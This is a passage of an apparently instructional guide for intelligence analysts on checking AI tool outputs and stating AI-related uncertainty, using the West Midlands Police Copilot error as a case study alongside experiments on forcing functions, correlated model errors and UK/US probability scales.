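This objection is serious for intelligence work. Suppose a minister wants to know whether a country is restarting a weapons programme, and the site tool correctly labels the country's known plant as inactive. The analyst trusts the label as much as the tool's record warrants and reports no sign of a restart. But the country has moved the work to a new building that nobody thought to photograph. No measure of reliance on the tool would detect this failure, because the label was correct and the analyst trusted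 it the right amount.

Benk and Sokol argue that a better formal theory of reliance would not be enough, because existing theories assume known goals and payoffs and so work only after someone has settled what the decision is. This seems right, but their alternative has difficulties too. They want researchers to judge a decision by its process rather than its outcome, yet they admit that few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning. They also propose that people and AI tools explore uncertainty together, but they report no experiment showing that this leads to better decisions.

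Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is useful for well-defined problems, and much of an analyst's use of AI involves such problems, like translating a document or checking whether a photograph shows a vehicle. Because these outputs can be judged right or wrong, over-reliance and under-reliance are meaningful and a unit can count them. The objection matters more when an AI coworker drafts a key judgement, because drafting also involves choosing which question to answer and which explanations to consider. An analyst might verify every sentence of the draft and still miss an explanation that it left out.

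## Checking an output and deciding how far to rely on it

An AI error can reach an official document because nobody checked the output. In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report on the risks of an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place. The false claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

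### How the West Midlands errors got through

The force wrote the report for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on crowd safety. Some press coverage confused the order of events, so Sir Andy Cooke set out the correct order in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Cooke was then chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces in England and Wales.

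On 1 October an officer spoke by video with Dutch police about the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam the year before. On 7 October the force gave the advisory group an oral briefing that Cooke judged broadly accurate. On 10 October the operation's gold commander, who had overall command, sent the group's chair a letter containing false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October the force gave another oral briefing, which did not repeat those statements, and the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's fans no tickets. The report with the invented match came later, for a meeting on 24 October where the group planned to reconsider the question.

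Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and attributed only the West Ham match to AI. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence of wider AI use. According to its *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, and the letter of 10 October already contained material from an AI search. The committee did not identify each of these claims. The advisory group gave its advice before it saw the invented match, but other AI-generated material may have influenced that advice. Cooke pointed out that the commanders would have had the letter's errors in mind when they decided what to recommend.

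The force had staff to validate intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the report's material never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. He also found confirmation bias. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the MPs' findings, the force readily accepted evidence that Maccabi's fans were dangerous and gave too little weight to authoritative sources that contradicted it.

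For example, the report stated that Maccabi fans had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". The Dutch police told inspectors that members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal. The force had already reviewed official Dutch reports that confirmed this.

The force then took weeks to find out where the West Ham match had come from. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, told MPs in December that it came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford had not initially known about it. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating five people. They include a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches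 and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. If someone had marked the text in the file "from Copilot, not checked", everyone who handled it later would have known that it was unverified AI output.

### The checks, in order

As a first check, before opening the tool's output, the analyst writes down a view, a rough probability and the main reason, such as "probably inactive, 35%, no lorries since June". This takes a minute or two and makes it possible to see later how far the tool changed the analyst's view, and whether its evidence justified the change. The analyst has to keep the note. The West Midlands officer who spoke to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of them, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

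Next, the analyst splits the output into claims that can each be true or false, since one sentence often contains several. The West Midlands report stated that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had apparently set out to target Muslim communities. That sentence makes claims about how many people took part, who they were, what they intended and whom they targeted. Cooke found evidence that Maccabi fans had targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities. A reviewer who could only pass or fail the whole sentence would have either lost the true part or kept the false part.

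The analyst then traces each claim to its original source, meaning the document, image or person with direct knowledge of the matter, not another summary or a second AI answer. The source has to exist. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The source also has to support the claim as the output uses it. According to the West Midlands report, 5,000 police officers were deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch police told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force as the number deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team. An analyst who only searched a record of the conversation for the number might have found it and accepted the claim.

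Tracing a claim to its origin also shows how many independent sources support it. If a chatbot's answer and three news articles all depend on one social media post, the analyst has one source. A claim with no traceable source can still be a lead worth following, but it shouldn't support a judgement.

The analyst then looks for evidence against the claim by asking what would be visible if it were false. If the site tool labels a site "active", the analyst might check power records or look for untouched snow at the gate. West Midlands Police asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's fans, although the club had played more recently in other countries. The force also recommended the ban before consulting Birmingham's Jewish community, and the committee concluded that this had limited the force's access to information that might have challenged its view. Looking for contrary evidence is also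 the analyst's best chance to notice an explanation the AI left out, because the analyst is no longer working only from the AI's list.

An AI-derived finding is decisive if the assessment's judgement would change without it, and decisive findings deserve the hardest check. An analyst can identify one by striking it out and rereading the argument. The West Ham match became the famous error, but the case for barring the fans would have been much the same without it. The committee identified the force's account of Amsterdam as the "tipping point", so the claims about Amsterdam needed the most checking. A second analyst who hasn't seen the tool's answer should examine the original evidence behind a decisive finding.

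These checks should happen before anyone commits to a conclusion, because people asked to justify a decision they have already made tend to look for evidence that supports it. On 9 October, the advisory group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale, and a week later the group accepted the recommendation. According to the committee, the group accepted it on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards, which gave the force an opportunity to "further harden" its case.

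### Judging first and forced pauses

The advice to form a view first has experimental support, though less than its popularity might suggest. Forming a view first is one of several procedures psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgement to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

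*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants worked without the AI, and some immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, sometimes with a confidence figure as well. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

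| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing procedures more than tripled the rate of right answers when the AI was wrong, but they made no significant difference overall. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that when the AI was right, people under a forcing procedure were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw its suggestion at once. The procedures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but apparently also a little less likely to follow good advice, which may have offset the benefit because good advice was three times as common.

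A forced pause is therefore worth requiring where accepting an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer, but not for every output. Participants also found the system more complex with a forcing procedure, though not more mentally demanding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can reduce performance as well as trust. Analysts may also find ways around a procedure that repeatedly annoys them.

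The experiment did not show that judging first works better than the 30-second wait or the button. Its practical advantage over a wait is that it leaves a written record. When the AI was wrong, people under a forcing procedure did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion (27% versus 49%). The participants were choosing food rather than weighing intelligence, but the gap is still a strong reason to have someone check decisive findings without seeing the AI's answer.

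### Explanations, training and disclosure of limits

Explanations, which software suppliers often offer as the remedy for over-reliance, can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In the meal experiment, everyone who received a suggestion also received an explanation, and those who saw both at once were right only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. An explanation is more likely to help when it makes the answer quicker to check, for example by linking a claim to the paragraph that supports it. A paragraph about why the tool classified a site as active takes time to read and may not help the analyst verify the classification.

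Telling users about a tool's limits takes very little effort, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 adults in Britain an AI system's assessments of 15 photographs of skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that most influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's result.

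Only the warning about limits reliably brought people's ratings closer to the AI's actual performance, and only for individual cases, not for general trust in the system. The set of cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction they received. The study also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following a wrong result. A unit might still put one sentence on the site tool's screen: "Wrong on about three in ten flags marked 90%." This gives analysts a number they can use, unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

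The evidence for training is weaker. Ventura and colleagues expected people to improve over the 15 cases, but they did not. This is unsurprising, because nobody told them which of the AI's results were right, so they had little to learn from. The comparison of West Point cadets with the public did not isolate the effect of training. A unit that wants to train its analysts could have them work through past cases with the tool, reveal the right answer after each one, and compare their over-reliance and under-reliance on fresh cases before and after the training. This takes staff time. The benefits may also fade, so the measurement is worth repeating some months later.

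### When an analyst makes a good tool worse

Checking an AI's output rests on the assumption that the person adds something. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

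People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. The likely explanation is that people who know a subject well can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who know it less well overrule the AI in the wrong places. Like the people judging hotel reviews, the site analyst described earlier did better with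 the tool than alone but worse than the tool by itself.

The kind of task made a significant difference across these experiments, but explanations and displays of the AI's confidence did not. Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance when people chose between fixed options and to improve it when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the improvement could have been due to chance. The experiments predate current language models and their results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular unit.

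A unit can run the same three-way comparison on its own baseline cases. If the tool beats the unit's analysts at labelling clear images, asking them to review every label will probably make the labels worse. They would do more good by adding evidence the tool doesn't have, such as an agent's report, or by taking over the kinds of image they label better than the tool does. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tested this kind of division, in which people and AI do separate parts of a task, and the average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance.

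### Why a second model's agreement is weak evidence

An analyst can get a quick check on an output by asking a second model, which takes seconds. This may reveal more than asking one model ten times, but how much more depends on whether the two models make their mistakes independently.

In the baseline test, the site tool raised 76 flags, of which 48 were right and 28 wrong. Suppose a second model has the same error rates, flagging 80% of active sites and 20% of inactive ones. If its errors are independent of the first tool's, it will also flag about 38 of the 48 active sites and about 6 of the 28 inactive ones. About 86% of the 44 sites flagged by both would then be active, compared with 63% of the 76 flagged by the first tool.

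Now suppose the same features, such as a lorry parked in one place for a year, cause errors in both models. The second model still has the same error rates overall, but it confirms 43 of the right flags and 22 of the wrong ones, so 66% of the 65 flags the models agree on are right. Checking with the second model has raised the hit rate by only 3 points. An analyst who assumed the models' errors were independent would report 86%, which is 20 points too high.

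The evidence suggests that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they would have chosen the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, but every pair did so more often. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so choosing two excellent models doesn't solve the problem.

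Adding more models to a check doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

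Models can all agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six more, 36 did. These models are now old, and a few of the errors may be mistakes in the answer key. But an analyst who saw 37 models give the same answer would have found it very hard to believe it was wrong.

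A second model's disagreement is more useful than its agreement. In the example with shared errors, 6 of the 11 flags that the second model rejects are wrong. An analyst can therefore use a second model to find outputs that need checking, without treating its agreement as corroboration. For corroboration, different evidence is better than a different model. A tool that uses power records is unlikely to make the same mistake about a parked lorry, whereas two models that read the same false report may both repeat it.

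### Dividing a fixed amount of checking time

For the site unit, checking all the tool's labels would take as long as doing the work without AI. At 15 minutes per site, either would take 50 hours for 200 new sites. If the unit requires full checking anyway, analysts short of time will probably skip some of it, so it is better to decide in advance which labels to leave unchecked.

The value of an hour's checking depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, how likely the check is to catch the error, how much harm the error would do and how long the check takes:

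harm avoided per hour = (chance of error × chance of catching it × cost of the error) / hours per check.

Suppose the 200 new sites resemble those in the baseline test and the unit has 18 hours for checking. Six of the flags are decisive findings, and the unit judges an error in one of them ten times as harmful as an ordinary error. The unit spends an hour checking each of those six and 15 minutes on every other check. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each check catches any error.

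| Group | Sites | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Time per check | Harm avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive flags, marked 90% | 6 | 30% | 10 | 1 hour | 3.0 |
| Other flags, marked 60% | 36 | 44% | 1 | 15 minutes | 1.8 |
| Other flags, marked 90% | 34 | 30% | 1 | 15 minutes | 1.2 |
| Sites not flagged | 124 | 10% | 1 | 15 minutes | 0.4 |

The unit works down the table, spending 6 hours on the decisive flags, 9 on the flags marked 60%, and the remaining 3 on 12 sites chosen at random from the other two groups. On average this finds 19 or 20 of the tool's 40 errors, including any in the decisive flags, and saves 32 of the 50 hours. Spending all 18 hours on 72 sites chosen at random would find about 14 errors and leave most of the decisive flags unchecked.

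The unit needs the random checks because the table depends on error rates that may be out of date. Without them, the unit would never look at a site the tool had not flagged, and would not notice if the tool had started to miss more active sites. The checks take time that, according to the table, would be better spent on the other flags marked 90%.

The harm assigned to each kind of error is a judgement, and changing it can change the order of checking. If the unit is searching for a hidden weapons plant, missing an active site might do five times as much harm as a false alarm. Checking sites that the tool did not flag would then avoid about 1.9 units of harm per hour, slightly more than checking the flags marked 60%. The error rates are also uncertain. The baseline test was too small to show conclusively that flags marked 60% are wrong more often than those marked 90%, so a unit with a strong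 reason to treat the two groups alike could do so.

An untested tool has no error rate to put in the table. A cautious unit could enter 50% until it has a measured rate, which would put even the tool's ordinary outputs above the tested tool's flags marked 60%. Checking its outputs would then take up most of the time the tool saves, and the unit might do better to spend those hours on a baseline test.

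## Writing AI-related uncertainty into an assessment

An analyst often has to write an assessment while some doubt about an AI tool remains, even after careful checking. Readers can allow for that doubt only if they know where it comes from and how much it matters. The United States and Britain both have official systems for expressing uncertainty, and although neither system mentions AI, an analyst can use either to describe a tool that may be failing.

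### The American and British systems

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for the country's intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts two sets of seven likelihood terms, with a percentage range for each term. The directive does not apply to purely law enforcement information. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

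| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% | Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% | Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just below 50% | Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
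| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% | Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just below 100% | Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scales differ most around the middle. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in American terms but a "realistic possibility" in British ones, and only the American scale has a term for exactly 50%. The British ranges, unlike the American ones, have gaps between them. These gaps seldom matter to an analyst who estimates in steps of five points, because every step from 5% to 95% except 50% has a British term, but they matter more when the figure comes from a calculation.

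British analysts express likelihood in words rather than numbers because most of their judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This reason is weaker for a tool with a baseline test, because the test supplies numbers, but the rest of the evidence usually has no measured error rate.

Both systems treat analytic confidence separately from likelihood. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They add a short statement on where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. American analysts can base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the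 topic.

Directive 203 bars American analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They would need two sentences to say "The site is likely active, with moderate confidence". The rule followed years of confusion, which researchers at the National Intelligence University described in a paper with information up to April 2019 that ODNI (2024) later released. They found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for confidence levels, that the same factors affected both confidence and likelihood, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate".

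The researchers gave an example of two statements that make no sense together: Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, and the analysts have low confidence in this judgement. Weak evidence can't support near-certainty, whether or not it comes from AI. The site tool has a recall of 80%, so a single flag could raise the probability that a site is active from 30% to 95% only if the tool wrongly flagged fewer than about 1.8% of inactive sites. Even if it had wrongly flagged none of the 140 inactive sites in the baseline test, that would not have established a rate this low, because the Wilson interval would still have reached 2.7%.

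### What a flag is worth when the tool may have degraded

Before choosing a term, the analyst has to work out how much the tool's output adds to the other evidence. If the analyst knows nothing else about a new site, the 30% base rate from the unit's baseline test is a reasonable prior (the probability before seeing the tool's output). A flag then multiplies the odds by four, as in that test, and raises the probability to 63%, which is "likely" on both scales.

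Now suppose winter haze raises the share of inactive sites the tool wrongly flags from 20% to 40%, while the tool still flags 80% of active sites. A flag then only doubles the odds that a site is active, from 3:7 (30%) to 6:7 (46%). A British analyst would call this a "realistic possibility" and an American would call it a "roughly even chance".

Often the analyst won't know whether the tool has degraded. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally probable that the tool still works as tested and that haze has doubled its wrong flags. Among 1,000 sites like those in the test, the tool would flag 240 of the 300 active sites either way. It would wrongly flag 140 of the 700 inactive sites if it still worked as tested and 280 if it had degraded, an average of 210. The chance that a flagged site is active is therefore 240 out of 450, or 53%. Averaging the chances for the two cases, 63% and 46%, would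 give 55%, or "likely". That is slightly too high because a degraded tool raises more flags, so the flag itself makes degradation a little more probable.

In general, let b be the prior, r the recall, f the tested rate of wrong flags, g the rate if the tool has degraded, and d the chance of degradation before the flag appeared. If recall stays the same, then

likelihood = (r × b) / (r × b + [(1 − d) × f + d × g] × (1 − b)).

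| Chance that the tool has degraded | Likelihood that the flagged site is active | UK term | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | Likely | Likely |
| 25% | 58% | Likely | Likely |
| 50% | 53% | None | Roughly even chance |
| 75% | 49% | Realistic possibility | Roughly even chance |
| 100% | 46% | Realistic possibility | Roughly even chance |

The 53% falls in the gap between "realistic possibility" and "likely" on the British scale. The analyst could round it to 55% and write "likely", but the 50% chance of degradation was only a guess. A guess of 40% would have given 55%, and a guess of 75% would have given 49%. Nobody can estimate the chance of degradation precisely enough to justify choosing either term over the other. It is better to write that the chance is close to even and explain why than to pick a standard term that hides this uncertainty.

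The same fault barely affects sites that the tool did not flag. An unflagged site had about a 10% chance of being active when the tool worked as tested, and has a 12.5% chance if wrong flags have doubled. It is still "highly unlikely" to be active in British terms and "very unlikely" in American ones. A unit that suspects this fault should therefore first review the judgements that relied on flags. If it suspected that the tool was missing more active sites, it would also need to review judgements that relied on the absence of a flag.

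The prior must not already include the tool's output. For example, an analyst might raise the prior from 30% to 50% because a partner agency reported activity at the site. If the partner used the same tool on the same image, counting its report and the flag separately would raise the likelihood to 80%, although they are the same piece of evidence.

### Why possible degradation also lowers confidence

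If analysts express their doubts about the tool only by lowering the confidence rating, and leave the likelihood at "likely", they will overstate the chance that the site is active. A reader deciding whether to send a reconnaissance aircraft would be acting on a 63% chance when the best estimate is 53%. If analysts lower only the likelihood, readers won't know that a new test of the tool could soon change the estimate.

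Possible degradation makes the basis for the likelihood less sound and less stable. If the tool works as tested, its hit rate is between about 52% and 73%, a wide range because the baseline test was small, but most of it falls within "likely". If the tool may have degraded, the central estimate could turn out to be either 63% or 46%, which is above or below even odds. One retest could change the judgement, so "low" confidence would be a fair rating if the flag is the main evidence.

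Likelihood and confidence can change separately, so lowering both does not count the same weakness twice. Suppose the analyst learns that the tool's rate of wrong flags is either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. The average is still 20%, so a flag still gives a likelihood of 63%. But the likelihood would be 77% if the rate is 10% and 53% if it is 30%, so confidence should fall. If a large retest instead confirms that the rate has risen to 40%, the likelihood falls to 46%, but confidence can recover because the analyst knows the error rate again.

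British analysts also have to decide which of the three categories a doubt about a tool belongs in. If the tool's flag is evidence about the site, it is part of the information base, so a drop in the tool's accuracy weakens that category. Relying on a tool that nobody has tested on the task is better treated as a failure of rigour. Complexity and volatility concerns the subject, for example how quickly the site's owners change what they do there. Whichever category the analyst chooses, naming the fault in the confidence statement helps readers more than a lower rating alone.

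Directive 203 also requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on and to explain what would follow if it proved wrong. When a tool is in doubt, one such assumption is often that it still works as it did in the baseline test. Analysts must also explain why a major judgement has changed since an earlier assessment. If the unit moves a site from "likely" to "roughly even chance" because of haze and doesn't say so, readers may assume that activity at the site has fallen.

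### Reducing many technical measures to one rating

Most assessments have no room for these calculations. Hughes and colleagues, writing for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), proposed simplifying the technical evidence in stages before it reaches the reader. The analyst starts with evidence such as error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and the origin of the model and its training data. The analyst reduces this to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and combines them into one rating of "statistical confidence". This rating informs both the Yardstick term and the confidence statement.

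Combining a tool's error rates into a single accuracy figure hides which kinds of mistake it makes. The site tool was right about 160 of the 200 test sites, or 80%. A more cautious tool might flag only 24 of the 60 active sites and 4 of the 140 inactive ones. It would also be right about 160 sites, but 24 of its 28 flags would be correct, or 86%. In British terms, a site it flagged would be "highly likely" to be active, while a site flagged by the site tool would be "likely" to be active. However, 21% of the sites the cautious tool left unflagged would be active, compared with 10% for the site tool.

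Information about training data may also get lost at this stage. A model trained only on summer images can be highly accurate and consistent until it is used on winter images.

A single rating that combines accuracy and consistency hides which of them is the problem. Suppose one tool is right 66% of the time every month, while another averages 80% but has varied between 66% and 94%. Both might be rated "moderate". If the analyst has the first tool's error rates, a calculation like the one above can allow for its mistakes. That is much harder for the second tool, because the analyst doesn't know how accurate it is today.

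Once the single rating has informed the official wording, readers can no longer tell how much of the uncertainty comes from the tool. The analyst may also have trouble applying the rating, because it doesn't include the base rate. With the same error rates, a flag from the tool gave a 63% chance in the unit's normal caseload but only 17% in the quiet region, and a rating of "moderate" could accompany either figure.

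Simplifying still makes sense because ministers have little time, and one official told Hughes and colleagues that a report requiring skill from its reader "has gone wrong". But the analyst should do the arithmetic first. The analyst can use the tool's recall and rate of wrong flags to estimate the likelihood, and its consistency to inform the confidence rating. If the service also wants a single statistical rating, the analyst can add one afterwards without basing the judgement on it. Hughes and colleagues based their proposal on interviews, focus groups and an exercise with officials, so there is no evidence yet that it makes assessments more accurate.

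### When to disclose that AI was used

Hughes and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment write guidance on AI-related uncertainty, with standard terms and a threshold for disclosure. The British text published in March 2025 contains neither. In the United States, Directive 203 doesn't mention AI, but it requires analysts to describe the methodologies behind their judgements. McMahon argues that the description could include a note on what an AI tool contributed.

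ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025, later amended), requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit this notice to protect operations, security, or sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for analysis they derive with AI, and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

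Most of the directive, including the disclosure rule, does not apply to free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else. This exemption seems hard to justify from the reader's point of view, because an invented fact from a public chatbot can mislead a minister as badly as one from an agency's own model.

A separate American standard from December 2024 covers how to cite public and commercial information. Federal News Network reported that it includes instructions for citing AI-generated reporting, image classifiers and other classification models, and generative AI. According to Pangea Research's summary, analysts must treat AI tools as sources and cite them in enough detail for readers to judge how far to trust the output. For the site tool, a useful citation would include the version, the date, the threshold for raising a flag and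 the error rates from the baseline test.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends a bill that would write Directive 203 into law and order a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence. The bill would also require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting.

These rules leave open how much AI use an analyst should disclose. The strictest approach is to label every AI contribution, separate it from the analyst's own work and record the prompts. The main argument for this is that AI can influence an assessment long before anyone writes a judgement. A model that suggests three explanations may steer the analyst away from a fourth, even if none of its words appear in the final text. Analysts may also underestimate this influence, so a rule that lets them decide which uses are important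 could miss some that matter most. Complete labels would help reviewers spot these uses and investigate mistakes later.

McMahon points out that analysts can't label AI use they don't know about. Even analysts who used the model themselves may be unable to tell their own ideas from the model's after a long conversation. Hughes and colleagues add that details about minor uses can overload readers, and can even lead them to give the tool more weight and neglect other sources. If nearly every assessment carries an AI label, the label will also stop helping readers decide which assessments need extra scrutiny.

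A reasonable compromise is to record every known use of AI in the working file but tell readers only about uses that could change the judgement. Without the flag, the example site would go from "likely" back to 30%, or "unlikely", so the flag is a decisive finding and the main text should mention it. If the tool had only corrected the spelling in the analyst's notes, an entry in the file would be enough.

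This test works poorly for tools that decide what the analyst sees. Suppose the unit examines only the 76 flagged sites in its 200-site test and reports that 48 sites are active. Removing any one flag would barely change that total, but the unit would have missed 12 active sites among the 124 that nobody examined. Its report should say that people checked only the flagged sites and that the true total is probably closer to 60.

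### Putting the technical detail in layers

Readers differ in how much technical detail they want. Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the main assessment understandable to people without technical training and making further information available on request, for instance in an annex. For the site tool, the main text might need only a sentence or two on why the flag matters and what could be wrong with it. A short supporting note could give the results of the baseline test, the conditions under which the unit ran it, and any signs that those conditions have changed.

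The full annex should include the counts of right and wrong outputs, their confidence intervals, the model version and settings, and the calculation that led to the likelihood, so that another analyst can check the work. It should also state the prior, because a reader with other information may start from a different one. A reader who thought the site had a 50% chance of being active before the flag could multiply the odds by four and get 80%, or by two and get 67% if the tool had degraded.

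Analysts must not use an annex to hide bad news. If haze could change the judgement from "likely" to "roughly even chance", that belongs in the main text, where a minister with two minutes to read the assessment will see it.

Hughes and colleagues also recommend training for analysts and decision-makers, and short expert briefings before important decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. They want individual organisations to approve each tool for each specific problem, under an accredited process. An analyst writing an annex could then cite an approved test instead of explaining the tool from scratch. But approval for summer images would be weak evidence of how the tool performs in haze, so the analyst would still have to check whether the approval covers the case at hand.

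### A weak statement and a better one

Suppose an American analyst has to report the flagged site while the unit waits for a retest. A weak version might read:

> AI-assisted analysis indicates that the site may be active. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, although AI tools can make mistakes.

"May be" could mean almost any probability. The warning about mistakes applies to every AI tool and doesn't help the reader judge this one. Nothing in the text explains why confidence is moderate, or reveals that the analyst would have reached a different judgement without the flag. A better version would be:

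> There is a roughly even chance that the site is active. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on an AI tool's reading of one satellite image. There is a roughly even chance that winter haze has doubled the rate at which the tool wrongly flags inactive sites. Without the flag, we would judge the site unlikely to be active. Last month we judged that it was likely active. We changed our judgement because we now doubt the tool, not because we have new evidence about the site. A retest next week should show whether we can return to last month's judgement.

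This version is longer, but each sentence gives the reader something to use. The person deciding whether to send an aircraft can see that waiting a week might settle the doubt about the tool. An analyst with less space could move last month's judgement to the second page if readers of the first page hadn't seen that judgement before.

A British analyst would need different wording for the first sentence, because the Yardstick has no term for 53%. One solution is to give the overall judgement in plain words and use the standard terms for the two possible states of the tool:

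> The chance that the site is active is close to even. If the tool is working as it did in our last test, the site is likely to be active. If haze has doubled its false alarms, there is a realistic possibility that the site is active.

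## How decision-makers understand the stated uncertainty

A reader may misread the probability even when the analyst chooses every term correctly. In the British statement about the site, "likely" meant a 63% chance and "realistic possibility" meant 46%. In one experiment, Dutch analysts and officer cadets typically took those phrases to mean 70% and 60%. A minister who read them the same way would miss the main point, that the site is probably inactive if the tool has degraded.

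### What people mean by "likely" and "unlikely"

Analysts don't agree among themselves on what these words mean. In *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami (2018) showed 26 British analysts 11 pictures of a spinner, with black covering between none and all of the circle. Asked to describe in words the chance that the pointer would land on black, the analysts used 145 distinct phrases. "Possible" covered chances from 10% to 60%, "unlikely" from 10% to 40% and "likely" from 60% to 80%. Nobody used "realistic possibility". The sample was small and came from one organisation, but everyone could see the exact chance in each picture, so the variety came from language and not from different views of the evidence.

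Readers differ at least as much. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart of people who might belong to an insurgent group, with a standard phrase on the line linking each person to the group. Participants' answers for "remote chance", which means no more than about 5% on the British scale, ranged from 5% to 65%, with a median of 30%. Their median for "highly unlikely" was 10%, so the group put the two lowest British terms in the wrong order. Reading in a second language may explain part of this, but allies often share intelligence in English with non-native speakers.

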